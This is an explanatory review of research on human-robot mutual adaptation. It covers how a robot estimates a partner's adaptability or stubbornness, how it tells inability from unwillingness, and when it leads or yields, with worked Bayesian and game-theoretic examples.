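# How an AI should treat partners who differ in willingness to adapt

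## What it means for a partner to be rigid or flexible

People and software agents differ in how far they are willing or able to change their behaviour to suit an AI they work with. The most flexible drop their own plan as soon as the AI does something different, and the most rigid keep to it whatever the AI does. An AI that meets both kinds has to work out which it is dealing with, then either push its own plan or adopt the partner's. When the AI serves many people, that choice also affects who gets good service and who has to adapt.

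*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes a person and a robot who have to carry a table out of a room. They can turn it clockwise, so that the robot faces the door, or counter-clockwise, so that the robot faces away from it. Clockwise is better because it gives the robot's forward-facing sensor a clear view of the way out. A person new to the robot does not know this and may well start turning the table the other way. If the two push in opposite directions, the table does not move.

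The robot can keep turning clockwise, accepting a brief deadlock, in case the person switches to its plan. This is called leading, which means acting so that a flexible partner moves to a different joint plan, often with worse results in the short term. Or the robot can yield, which means giving up its own plan and following the partner's. The wiser choice depends on the person's adaptability, meaning how likely they are to change their way of acting to fit the robot's. Nikolaidis and colleagues write adaptability as a probability, α. After a disagreement, a person with α = 1 switches to the robot's way at the next step, and a person with α = 0 never does. A rigid partner keeps to their own way of acting whatever the AI does, whether from choice or from inability, and a flexible partner changes in response to the AI. The robot cannot see α and has to estimate it from what the person does.

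Nikolaidis and colleagues compared three robots in an online experiment with 69 people, who clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. One robot always turned the table clockwise, which was the better plan, so people had to go along or never finish. Another learned each person's preference by swapping roles with them in a practice round. Both are examples of one-way adaptation, in which only one side changes. The third robot started clockwise and gave way only to people who kept resisting. This is mutual adaptation, in which each side changes in response to the other. With this robot, 57% of people ended up using the better plan, compared with 26% with the robot that had learned their preference. The robot that never gave way got everyone to use the better plan, but people rated it less trustworthy than the mutually adapting robot, by a margin that was barely statistically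 significant.

The best arrangement for a job depends partly on who knows more. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) treats a robot on an assembly line as an assistant that should learn how the mechanic likes to work. A robot that knows something the person doesn't has reason to act as an equal partner and guide them.

When both partners adapt, they can fail to settle on a plan. In a pilot with 30 people, the robot's model of the person covered only one step of history, and in 23% of cases the robot and the person swapped plans back and forth, like pedestrians who keep stepping the same way to let each other pass. The swapping would have stopped if either one had stuck to a plan.

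Researchers do not use terms for adaptation consistently. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024), a review of work on two-way adaptation, found researchers using "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably. About 6% of the papers it assessed described adaptation in only one direction.

### Will not, cannot, or has good reason not to

Suppose the person keeps pushing counter-clockwise, and the robot observes only that the table does not move. The person may simply prefer that direction, or a bad shoulder may make the clockwise turn impossible. They may also have noticed a loose floorboard on the clockwise side that the robot's sensor missed, in which case the robot's plan is wrong.

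*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) gives a household example in which a person leaves the robot to carry a bulky object, or keeps avoiding one part of the house. The person may be dividing the labour deliberately, or may be unable to do that part of the job. The paper distinguishes a partner's preferences, or what they want to do, from their capabilities, or what they are able to do, and points out that the difference changes which tasks the robot should assign to whom. It also affects whether the robot should try to lead, because pushing may persuade a partner who merely prefers another way but only wastes the time of one who cannot comply.

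People can hold to their first choice for different reasons. Nikolaidis and colleagues ran a follow-up in which a person and a robot met in a hallway, with the robot programmed to prefer whichever side the person had chosen. They then asked people whether they had kept to their initial preference, and why. One person wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." Another wrote, "I tend to stick with my initial choices." The first person held firm because they expected the robot to give way, while the second described something closer to a habit. Others said they were on the correct side because people should walk on the right, a social rule that the robot's model did not include. Of those who had given way in the table task but held firm in the hallway, 29% gave this reason.

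People can also misread why a robot won't adapt. When a robot would not turn a table the way they wanted, some people called it stubborn and some thought it could not move backwards. Others thought it wanted to face the door, which was closest to the truth.

Clinicians override between 46% and 96% of computerised medication alerts, according to a systematic review cited in *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). Singh and colleagues, who work at a company that deploys clinical AI, sort overrides by cause. In their hypothetical examples, one clinician rejects a recommendation because the patient has admitted to not taking their medicines, which the chart does not show. Another, two years out of training, rejects advice to start a heart-failure drug because he has never started a patient on it and does not trust his own skill. Neither records the reason for the override.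 If 35 of 50 clinicians reject the drug because they lack confidence in their own skill, a system that treats every rejection as evidence against the advice will stop recommending the right treatment. That risk is real enough, and flexible partners create a similar one. Singh and colleagues also imagine a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without weighing them. She would look like an ideal partner, but her agreement would provide almost no information about whether the recommendations were right.

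*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, measures how often a partner who won't follow an algorithm knows better, using judges who see its recommendation before deciding bail. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness, and suggestive evidence indicates that they made more use of relevant private information. An AI that treated every override in that court as informed would be wrong about most judges, but if it treated them all as uninformed, it would lose the most valuable corrections.

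A partner may also fail to follow because they have not understood what the AI wants. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) repeated the table task with 151 people and let some of the robots speak. When the robot could only push, 60% of people adopted its plan. Everyone did when it could also say "Let's rotate the table clockwise". So α depends partly on how the AI communicates, and a low value measured with one kind of signal may not hold with another. When the robot could instead say that it thought it knew the best way, 79% adopted its plan, which was not reliably more than with the silent robot, and several people did not believe it. The robot held the private information in this case, and people could not tell whether it had a good reason or was just being stubborn.

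### Policies, payoffs and beliefs

Most of the research on such cases uses terms from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation an agent may face, such as "turn clockwise until the person has resisted twice, then follow them." A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent. An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what it expects the other agent to do.

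A partner's type is a label for the policy they follow, or for the trait that shapes it, such as their α. Types make the problem manageable because people vary less than they could. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues summarise assembly work in which people kept to a few dominant strategies, even though the task allowed a very large number of action sequences. Before a new partner acts, the AI has only a prior belief, which assigns a probability to each type. After each action, the AI updates its belief to give more weight to the types that made the action likely.

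Suppose half of all people never switch, and the other half switch three times in four after a disagreement. One refusal raises the probability that the robot's partner never switches from 50% to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. These probabilities are only about whether the person will switch, so the robot can't tell from them whether the cause is preference, a bad shoulder or a loose floorboard.

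Ad hoc teamwork is the study of how an agent can cooperate with partners it has not met, trained with or agreed a plan with. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists the field's standard assumptions. The agent and its teammates do not coordinate beforehand. The agent cannot rewrite its teammates' policies, though it may influence what they do, and some teammates adapt. All teammates share a common objective, and any private goals they have do not conflict with it. The field also assumes that every teammate has skills useful for the task. The problem as stated therefore excludes partners who can contribute nothing to the task and partners who want something incompatible with the shared objective.

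Some of the newest studies focus less on partners who know something the agent does not. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained agents for a cooking game with partners who adapt, including some who could prepare only certain recipes, but left the study of people with private information about the task to future work.

### Shared interests and conflicting ones

In simulations of the table task, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues gave the team a reward of 20 for the better way out, 15 for the worse and nothing otherwise. Counting that reward as each carrier's payoff gives the payoff matrix below, with the robot's payoff first in each cell.

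| | Person turns clockwise | Person turns counter-clockwise |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot turns clockwise** | 20, 20 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot turns counter-clockwise** | 0, 0 | 15, 15 |

The robot and the person can get stuck even though they have exactly the same interests. If either expects the other to turn counter-clockwise, the best response is to do the same, because that earns 15 instead of 0. Once both expect the worse way, neither gains by switching alone. Leading is an attempt to get both to switch. The simulations discounted rewards by a tenth for each step of delay, so if leading gets the person to switch one step late, the better way is still worth 18, more than the 15 available immediately from the worse way.

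Suppose leaving the room backwards is harder than leaving it forwards, and that the robot's owner cares only about how hard the robot's job is, while the person cares only about their own. The robot leaves facing forwards if the pair turns clockwise, and the person does if they turn counter-clockwise.

| | Person turns clockwise | Person turns counter-clockwise |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot turns clockwise** | 20, 15 | 0, 0 |
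| **Robot turns counter-clockwise** | 0, 0 | 15, 20 |

The person and the robot would both still rather agree than not, but each prefers a different direction. If the person will never switch, the robot's best response is to turn counter-clockwise, and the person gets 20. Rigidity can therefore benefit the rigid person here, whereas under the first table it could only hurt them.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 research agenda, calls the first kind of situation pure common interest, where any gain for one party is a gain for the other, and the second kind mixed motives. Pure conflict, where one party's gain is always the other's loss, is rare by comparison and leaves no room for cooperation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applies a similar division to failures, using "miscoordination" for agents with the same objectives and "conflict" for those with mixed motives. A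 deadlock can arise in either kind of situation, and an AI that mistakes one kind for the other will misjudge the effect of yielding. Giving way to a rigid partner saves 15 points for each side under the first table, while under the second it also gives the partner the better share.

### Results and burdens

The team's total result and each partner's own result are easy to confuse when judging how well an AI treats its partners. In the second table, the total is 35 whichever way the carriers agree to turn, so a designer who looked only at totals would see no difference between a robot that always yields and one that never does.

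The remaining quantity is each partner's adaptation burden, the effort, time or loss they bear to be served well. Neither table includes it. Suppose that in the first table, the effort and confusion of changing plan are equivalent to losing 6 points for the person. Going clockwise still raises the total from 30 to 34, but the person gets 14 instead of the 15 they would have had their own way, so only the robot benefits. The burden might be far more than 6 for somebody with a bad shoulder.

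Burden can be measured separately from success. In a user study with 25 people, Biswas and colleagues counted how often a human and an agent delivered a dish together, and asked the people about their workload. Teams with the researchers' agent delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes (single attempts at a dish), compared with 52.0% for teams with a rival agent, and people reported feeling less pressed for time. Success and burden both improved in this study, but the arithmetic of the table shows that one can improve without the other.

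Whether rigid or flexible partners do worse depends on the setting, and both biases are common. An AI that adapts to everyone gives more to the rigid partner when interests conflict, while a service that expects its users to adapt and learns from those who stay gives more to the flexible one.

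## Estimating how adaptable a partner is

A robot can learn a new partner's adaptability, α, only by watching what the partner does when the two push in different directions. Nikolaidis and colleagues formalized this estimate in their Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model. Kumar and colleagues still list the model in their review as a guide for systems in which both sides adapt.

### Modes, memory and switching

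In the model, a mode is a complete way of doing the job, covering what both partners do at each step. The table task has two modes, one in which both partners turn the table clockwise and one in which both turn it counter-clockwise. At any moment the person is following one mode and can see which one the robot is following. Each push belongs to only one mode, so the robot can tell the person's mode from a single push. If two modes began with the same movements, the robot would have to infer the person's mode as well as α, and Nikolaidis and colleagues left that case for later work.

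The person's memory covers only the last k steps. Their mode is the one they followed most often in those steps, and the robot's mode is determined the same way. The memory limit is based on Herbert Simon's argument that people often lack the time and mental capacity to make perfectly rational decisions. Nikolaidis and colleagues thought it suited a fast task like carrying a table, and they set k to 3 in their main experiment.

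When the person's mode differs from the robot's, the person switches to the robot's mode with probability α. The model also allows a small probability, ε, that the person takes an action that fits neither mode. In that case, the robot does not update its estimate of α.

The robot can see the table's angle and who pushed which way over the last three steps, so only α is hidden. Nikolaidis and colleagues let α take five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), which they found were enough to capture the differences between people in this task. Combined with 734 visible situations, that makes 3,670 states, few enough for a computer to work out in advance a good action for each situation and each belief about α. During the task, the robot takes the planned action for its current belief, watches how the person responds, and updates the belief.

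### Working the update by hand

The robot updates its estimate of α using Bayes' rule. For each possible value of α, it multiplies the probability it had given that value by the probability of the person's response if that value were correct, which is α for a switch and 1 − α for a refusal. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the robot starts with no idea how adaptable the person is, so it gives each of the five values of α a probability of 0.2. The person refuses to switch. Multiplying each probability by 1 − α gives 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 and 0, which add up to 0.5. Dividing each product by 0.5 gives the second row of the table. After another refusal, the products are 0.4, 0.225, 0.1, 0.025 and 0, which add up to 0.75. Dividing each by 0.75 gives the third row.

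| | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **After one refusal** | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **After two refusals** | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 |
| **After one refusal, then a switch** | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |

The mean is also the robot's estimate of the probability that the person will switch the next time they disagree. It falls from one in two to one in four after the first refusal and to one in six after the second, so the first refusal changes the forecast much more. If the person switches after refusing once, the mean returns to 0.5, but the robot has more information than it had at the start because it has ruled out that the person always switches or never does.

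The first clash does not count as a refusal, because the person had not yet seen what the robot would do and had nothing to switch to. The robot's belief about how adaptable the person is therefore stays uniform after that clash, and it takes three clashes to observe two refusals.

When the robot and the person follow the same mode, the person's actions give no information about their adaptability, α. In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, the paper by Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues that introduced the model, the robot's belief about α stops changing at that point. If both are turning clockwise, the person will push the same way whether they keep to their own mode or switch to the robot's. That push has probability 1 whatever α is, so the update multiplies every entry in the belief by 1 and leaves it unchanged.

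The robot can only learn α by disagreeing, which lowers its reward if the partner won't switch. With the rewards used earlier, which shrink by a tenth for each step of delay, a robot whose partner never switches would earn 15 by yielding at once. If it waits for two refusals first, it loses three steps and earns about 10.9. A robot that always yields at once avoids this loss, but it never finds out which of its partners would have switched.

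Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that in a job with several stages, such as getting a table out of a room and then through a narrow corridor, the robot might do best to disagree with the person at the stage where a delay matters least. It might do so even when the person is already doing that stage the best way, just to see how they respond.

The starting belief matters too, because most people will give the robot only one or two responses to learn from. In their study of robots that speak, Nikolaidis and colleagues replaced the uniform starting belief with one based on data. They had people do the table task and estimated each person's α as the number of times they switched divided by the number of disagreements. They used the distribution of these estimates as the robot's starting belief about the next person. They also estimated compliance, or how likely people were to follow a spoken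 command, and found that most people switched as soon as the robot told them to.

The simple ratio is better for describing a group than for judging one person early on. Someone who has refused once gets a ratio of 0, the same as someone who has refused ten times. The Bayesian update gives the person who has refused once a mean of 0.25.

### How many steps to remember

The memory length, k, affects what counts as a refusal. Suppose the person pushes counter-clockwise and the robot clockwise for two steps. At the third step both switch direction, so they are still stuck. At the fourth, the person goes back to pushing counter-clockwise.

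If k is 1, the robot considers only the third step, when the person pushed clockwise and the robot counter-clockwise, so the person's return to counter-clockwise looks like a switch to the robot's mode. If k is 3, the person's usual direction is counter-clockwise and the robot's is clockwise, so the same push counts as a refusal to switch. Continuing the hand calculation gives a mean α of 0.58 and a most likely value of 0.75 for the one-step memory, and a mean of 0.43 and a most likely value of 0.25 for the three-step memory.

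This is what went wrong in the pilot described earlier, where k was 1 and some pairs kept swapping plans. When people went back to their original direction, the robot inferred that they were adapting and kept to its own plan, expecting them to follow. Most participants still rated the robot well, but some were strongly dissatisfied.

Increasing the memory length k makes the number of states grow exponentially and the robot slower to respond when someone really changes. Nikolaidis and colleagues chose k = 3 because it described people's behaviour well in this task, but it may not do so in another.

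### Whether an estimate carries over

In the model, a partner's adaptability, α, stays fixed for the whole task. If it were a stable trait, a robot could measure it once and use it again the next day or on a different job. Nikolaidis and colleagues tested both kinds of reuse.

To study repeats of the same job, researchers had 43 people do the table task in two parts and reset the robot's belief in between. In the first part 47% of people followed the robot's plan, and in the second 53% did, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone who had adapted stayed with the robot's plan, and only 13% of those who had held out switched to it. The holdouts trusted the robot more after the first part, which the researchers had expected would make them more willing to switch. But they had also become more confident in their own ability, probably because their way had just worked.

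People who started with more trust in the robot and less confidence in themselves were more likely to adapt, and the two ratings together correctly classified 74% of participants. A robot could therefore ask two short questions before starting and use the answers to set its initial belief about how adaptable its partner is, without needing a deadlock.

To test whether adaptability carried over to a different task, the researchers had people pass a robot in a hallway. They first ran this task on its own with 65 people, and 48% gave way to the robot. The robot's final estimate of α averaged 0.85 for those who gave way and 0.07 for those who did not. This gap is partly expected, because the robot calculated α from the same choices that determined each person's group.

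Another 58 people did the table task and then the hallway task. Of those who held out over the table, 79% held out again in the hallway, while only 50% of those who adapted in the first task adapted again. The link was statistically significant but weak, and behaviour in the first task explained about 12% of the variation in the second.

A robot could use a person's earlier behaviour to set its starting belief that they will adapt, at 21% if they held out before and 50% if they adapted. But that behaviour would be little help in predicting what any one person will do. Guessing that everyone would repeat their earlier behaviour would be right for 79% of those who had held out and 50% of those who had adapted, and guessing that nobody would adapt would be right just as often.

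Part of what carried over was probably learned during the experiment. Everyone who held out over the table had seen the robot give in, which is probably why some of them expected it to give way in the hallway. People who had adapted immediately had never seen it give in, so they had less evidence about whether it would. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that people adapt less the more adaptable they believe the robot to be, though they did not test this. If they are right, a robot's estimate of someone's α partly reflects how adaptable that person thinks the robot is, and a robot that yields to people teaches them to hold out.

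People can also change within a single task. In the study with speech, many of those with an α of 0.5 or more became fully adaptable after the robot said it knew the best way, while some with a low α did not change. A model that treats α as fixed adjusts slowly to such a change. For example, if someone refuses five times and then hears a good argument that makes them certain to switch, the hand calculation still gives them a mean α of only 0.31 after their first switch.

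Newer methods try to account for partners who change by giving old evidence less weight. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) uses a "forgetting factor", tested in simulation, and *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) lets the partner change strategy partway through. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), software agents separately estimate how cooperative and how competent another player is, but have no mechanism for discounting old evidence. When the other player's traits flipped halfway through a 50-round game, the agents detected the new traits less accurately than they detected traits that had stayed the same. They often kept proposing joint plans for several rounds after a cooperative player turned uncooperative. However, a robot that discards old evidence too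 quickly will have to provoke the same disagreement again.

### Stubbornness read from force and from discomfort

The table task recorded only which button people clicked. When a robot and a person physically carry something together, or walk arm in arm, the robot can also sense how hard the person is pushing.

Schneider, Straky and colleagues (2024), in *Reacting on human stubbornness in human-machine trajectory planning*, use that force to estimate stubbornness on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. Their example is a robot that accompanies a patient along a hospital corridor. The estimate is the product of two fractions. The first is the sideways force as a share of the maximum the system allows for. The second is 1 when the robot's current movement matches the movement the person asked for a moment ago, and it falls as the gap between the two grows.

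The second fraction is odd because a wider gap between the robot's movement and what the person wants lowers the estimate of stubbornness, even though the researchers assume that people become more stubborn as that gap grows. They reason that a person who accepts a gap without pushing harder is being somewhat compliant. Both ideas are plausible, but they imply opposite effects, and only data from people could show which is closer to the truth.

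Schneider and colleagues tested the formula in one simulation, with a simulated person who wants to steer round a puddle. The person pushed sideways with 3 newtons, then 4, then 5, and the estimate settled at about 0.33, 0.44 and 0.5. As the estimate rose, the robot gave up more of its own path, and it returned to that path when the pushing stopped. The force followed a fixed script, so the simulated person did not ease off when the robot began to move aside. The test shows that the formula gives higher numbers for harder pushes, which follows from the way it is written. Schneider and colleagues say that a validation study is still to come. They also question whether one force can reveal both where a person wants to go and how much they care about going there. A patient leaning on the robot for balance could also register as stubborn, while one too weak to push hard would register as compliant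 however much they minded.

Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, treat stubbornness as something that builds up. A person and a robot carry an object past obstacles, and several routes are possible. At each step, the robot works out the probability that the person would rather be on a different route and adds it to a running total of discomfort, g. Stubbornness, φ, is then

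φ = φ₀ × exp(g / η),

where φ₀ is the person's stubbornness at the start and η is their tolerance. Once φ passes 1, the robot stops leading and follows the person for the rest of the task.

Suppose φ₀ is 0.5, and at every step there is an even chance that the person would prefer another route. Someone with an η of 5 reaches the limit at the seventh step, someone with 10.5 at the fifteenth, and someone with 15 at the twenty-first. Mahmud and colleagues chose these three values of η to represent sensitive, medium and tolerant people. They based the values on a study in which 20 participants watched videos of a robot leading the way along different routes and said when they would stop following it.

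They then simulated the carrying task in four environments. In the fourth, a robot that followed the person's preferred route from start to finish had an average penalty of 2,280 for distance and collision risk. For a robot that led until φ passed 1, the penalty was 2,214 with a sensitive partner and 1,767 with a medium or tolerant one. By the time the medium partner's patience ran out, at step 42, the pair had moved far enough that the person now preferred the robot's route.

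Part of the gain comes from how the comparison was set up. Mahmud and colleagues judged performance by the robot's own standard, and the rival robot never led, so a robot that leads for longer had an advantage from the start. Participants also watched videos and carried nothing, which tries their patience much less than being steered the wrong way while carrying a heavy object.

Their φ also differs from α in its inputs. In the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model, the robot estimates α from what the person does. The formula for φ doesn't include the person's own pushes, so φ is a forecast of when an average person with that tolerance would lose patience. Because φ can only rise, each step of leading someone the wrong way brings them closer to losing patience. If people do behave like this, testing a partner by disagreeing with them makes them more rigid, a drawback that a model with a fixed α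 leaves out.

Stubbornness estimators could feasibly be tested on people carrying real objects with a robot. In *Proactive Robot Control for Collaborative Manipulation Using Human Intent* (2023), ten people each carried a tray with a robot 24 times, communicating only through touch. Before each trial, the experimenters told the person where to take the tray and how committed to be to that goal. The robot had no access to either instruction. Researchers could use the same design and compare each estimate of stubbornness with the level of commitment they had assigned.

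### Telling "cannot" from "will not"

After two refusals, the robot's mean estimate of the person's adaptability, α, is 0.17 whether the person prefers counter-clockwise, has a bad shoulder, has seen a loose floorboard, or is distracted and has not noticed which way the robot is pushing.

Seeing more refusals does not help the robot learn why a person refuses. Suppose it starts out 70% confident that the person refuses out of mere preference, and gives 10% to each of the three other causes. If all four causes lead to a refusal every time, Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by 1, and after twenty refusals the probabilities are still 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. To tell the causes apart, the robot needs to observe something that would turn out differently depending on the cause.

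The online table task could not have revealed this problem, because every participant could click either button. When the robot told people which way to turn, everyone complied. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore tested their estimates only on people who were able to switch.

How a partner refuses can provide some evidence of whether they are unable or unwilling to adapt. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment in which a person repeatedly passed food to a chimpanzee and then sometimes failed to. In some trials the person was unwilling and teased the chimpanzee with the food, and in others the person was unable and dropped it on the way. The researchers closely matched the food's movement and the person's gaze across the two kinds of trial, so any difference in the chimpanzee's response would have to come from the reason for the failure. *Dogs distinguish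 human intentional and unintentional action* reports the finding stated in its title. A robot that records only which way the table turned discards this evidence. Someone with a bad shoulder might begin the clockwise turn, wince and stop, while someone who prefers the other way might never begin it.

Three other kinds of evidence would separate the four people more reliably. The table below sets out what each of them would probably do.

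| Reason for refusing | The pair carry a light box clockwise in another room | The robot explains that its sensor needs to face the door | The robot asks, "Is something stopping you from turning clockwise?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preference** | May turn either way | May switch | Says no, or gives a preference |
| **Bad shoulder** | Turns only if the lighter load makes it possible | Cannot switch | Mentions the shoulder, if willing to |
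| **Distraction** | Turns once they notice the robot's push | Switches if they are now listening | Says they had not noticed |
| **Loose floorboard** | Turns clockwise | Keeps refusing | Mentions the floorboard |

Changing the task can show whether a problem comes from the partner or from something local, such as a loose floorboard, because an inability tends to follow a person from job to job. Tisnikar and colleagues use this principle in a method that describes a partner's abilities as a list of yes-or-no entries, such as whether the partner can chop vegetables or handle plates. After each task, the robot generates hundreds of possible lists, simulates how the pair would have done the task under each, and keeps the lists whose simulations resemble what happened. It then averages the lists it has kept over several tasks.

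In a simulated household with 20 abilities to identify, the method made almost no errors after five tasks. But the simulated partner always followed the best plan for its abilities, which people don't always do. When 15 people played a cooking game in which the researchers had blocked some of their actions, the method got between 46% and 75% of the ten abilities wrong, depending on which actions were blocked. Random guessing would get about half wrong. The robot was comparing each person with a single ideal plan, but people with the same abilities did the job in different ways. A second version compared each person with up to 50 different plans and still got between 27% and 39% wrong. Neither version estimates preferences, and Tisnikar and colleagues name estimating abilities and preferences together as a next step.

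An explanation helps a robot distinguish people who could switch from people who could not. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 30% chance that its partner is unable to turn clockwise and a 70% chance that the partner prefers not to. It explains about the sensor, which would persuade half of those who prefer not to. If the partner switches, the robot can rule out inability. If the partner refuses again, the chance of inability rises to 46%. Another silent push would have left it at 30%, because someone with a firm preference would resist that too. The method depends on the person believing the robot, and in the table task with speech several people did not.

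In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) had 18 people do household jobs, such as packing a gift box, with a robot that explains and negotiates. A language model uses the conversation to estimate the probability that the person will help with the next step. In one trial the estimate fell to 0.05 after two refusals. The robot then explained that it could not use scissors, the person agreed to its next two requests, and the estimate rose to 0.8. Across the study, people accepted 55% of requests at first and 86% after negotiation, which included explanations and offers to split the work. Many of the first refusals were evidently not firm, so a robot that treated them as a fixed trait would have given up on people who were willing to help after negotiation.

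Yu and colleagues assume that the person can do every step, so their system treats every refusal as unwillingness. But one of their own conversations includes two refusals that had different causes and needed different responses. The robot asked someone to open a package with the scissors on the coffee table, and the person replied that there were no scissors there. The person was unable to do the step, and bringing the scissors would fix that. The person then said that the robot should do the cutting, apparently unaware that it could not, and agreed to cut once the robot explained.

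Yu and colleagues' check on the estimates does not address this either. They compared the estimates with the share of requests the person had accepted so far, which is the same whatever the reasons for refusing, and found an average error of 0.11. The estimate also made little difference to the outcome in simulation. The full system finished the job in 51 of 80 trials and a version without the estimate finished it in 50, although the simulated person did slightly less of the work with the full system. Conversation mattered much more, as the team finished in only 4 of 80 trials when only the human could start one.

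Asking the person directly can distinguish all four causes at once, and may reveal one that the designers never listed. It also takes less time than a deadlock. The answer may be unreliable, though, because some people will not want to tell a machine about a bad shoulder, and this matters most for disabled users. A robot could treat the answer as strong but not conclusive evidence and keep watching what the person does. If they say that nothing is wrong but wince at every clockwise turn, the robot has reason to stop pushing that way.

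## Deciding when to lead a partner and when to yield

Even an adaptable partner may not be worth leading, because leading lowers the team's results at first and the job may end before later gains make up for the loss. *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team* (Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, 2009) studies this trade-off in a small game. In each round, an agent, A, and its teammate, B, each choose one of three actions at the same time, without communicating. The payoffs in the table go to the team as a whole, so A cannot gain at B's expense.

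| | B plays b0 | B plays b1 | B plays b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays a0** | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| **A plays a1** | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| **A plays a2** | 0 | 33 | 40 |

A and B have been playing a0 and b0, which earns 25 a round. They would earn 40 with a2 and b2, but B does not switch to b2 unprompted, perhaps because it does not know the payoffs well enough or does not trust A to play a2. If B always plays b0, A can do no better than 25 a round and should stay on a0. If B adapts by choosing its best response to A's previous action, A can lead it to b2, and they can earn 40 a round.

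### Two ways to lead

A could jump straight to a2. B is still responding to a0, so it plays b0 and the team earns nothing that round. B then responds to a2 with b2, and the team earns 40 from then on.

A could also move gradually. It first plays a1 while B is still on b0, for a payoff of 10. B then responds with b1 as A moves to a2, for a payoff of 33, and B reaches b2 in the next round.

Stone and colleagues compare paths by adding up how far each round falls short of 40, including a shortfall of 15 in the starting round. The total shortfall is 15 + 40 = 55 for the direct path and 15 + 30 + 7 = 52 for the gradual path. The gradual path takes a round longer to reach 40 but has the smaller total because it avoids the round that earns nothing.

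The comparison reverses if B has a longer memory. Suppose B chooses its best response to an even mix of A's last two actions. After a single a2, B expects 20 from b2, 17 from b1 and 12.5 from b0, so it moves to b2 and the direct path still loses 55 in payoff. After a single a1, B's best response is still b0, and the best path that starts with a1 loses 89. The agent therefore needs to know whether and how its partner responds. Stone and colleagues' method finds the best path quickly when B remembers one round, but the computation grows exponentially with the length of B's memory.

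### How likely the partner must be to adapt

Stone and colleagues assume that A knows how B behaves and that the game lasts long enough to recover the early losses. This report's calculation below drops both assumptions.

Suppose there are T rounds left. A believes that B adapts with probability p, and that otherwise B always plays b0. A tries the gradual path and gives up after two failed rounds. It needs two because B plays b0 in the first round either way, so only the second round shows which kind of partner B is. The total payoffs are:

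- If A yields from the start, the team earns 25T.
- If A leads and B adapts, the team earns 10 + 33 + 40(T − 2) = 40T − 37.
- If A leads and B never moves, the team earns 10 + 0 + 25(T − 2) = 25T − 40.

Leading has the higher expected payoff when

p(40T − 37) + (1 − p)(25T − 40) > 25T,

which simplifies to

p > 40 / (15T + 3).

With four rounds left, A should lead only if the probability that B adapts is above about 0.63. With ten rounds left, that threshold falls to 0.26. With two rounds left, it is above 1, so yielding is better even if B is certain to adapt. If A thinks B has a 40% chance of adapting, it should lead when at least seven rounds remain and yield otherwise.

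A can also lead more cautiously by staying on a1 for the second round and moving to a2 only after seeing B move. Compared with the gradual path, this loses 10 if B adapts and gains 10 if B does not, so it is better when p is below one half. With ten rounds left, it lowers the minimum p at which leading is worthwhile from 0.26 to 0.23.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

In the two-player game, A can recover from a wrong guess about B by going back to a0. Recovering is harder in larger teams. *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates* (Agmon and Stone, 2012) gives an example in which one agent tries to lead two teammates, each of whom responds to what the other two did last. The best outcome is worth 20, but the agent can achieve at most 8 because each teammate's current action is the best response to the other's, whatever the agent does.

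The agent may also be unsure what kind of teammate it has. Agmon, Barrett and Stone (2014), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Leading Ad Hoc Teams*, consider a teammate who might only respond to the others' last actions, or might know the payoffs and also be trying to lead. In a team of four or more, assuming that the teammate only responds, and adjusting later if that proves wrong, can permanently lower the team's payoff. In one of their examples, the team can reach an outcome worth 20 a round if the agent's first action suits the teammate's actual type. Otherwise, the other two teammates settle into a cycle that averages 3.5 a round, and nobody can get them out of it, even after the agent discovers its mistake.

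Their algorithm, REACT (Reducing Expected Action Costs for Teamwork), identifies such points of no return in advance. It maps every combination of actions in the game and every possible move between them. For each type of teammate, it finds the best outcome the team could sustain and the lowest-cost path to it. Where the paths for different types separate, it averages each available action's long-run payoffs, weighted by the probability of each type, and picks the action with the highest average, using the cost of the path only to break ties.

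In the example, suppose there is an 80% chance that the uncertain teammate knows the payoffs. The action that suits a teammate who knows them has an expected long-run payoff of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 16.7 per round, compared with 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 6.8 for the alternative.

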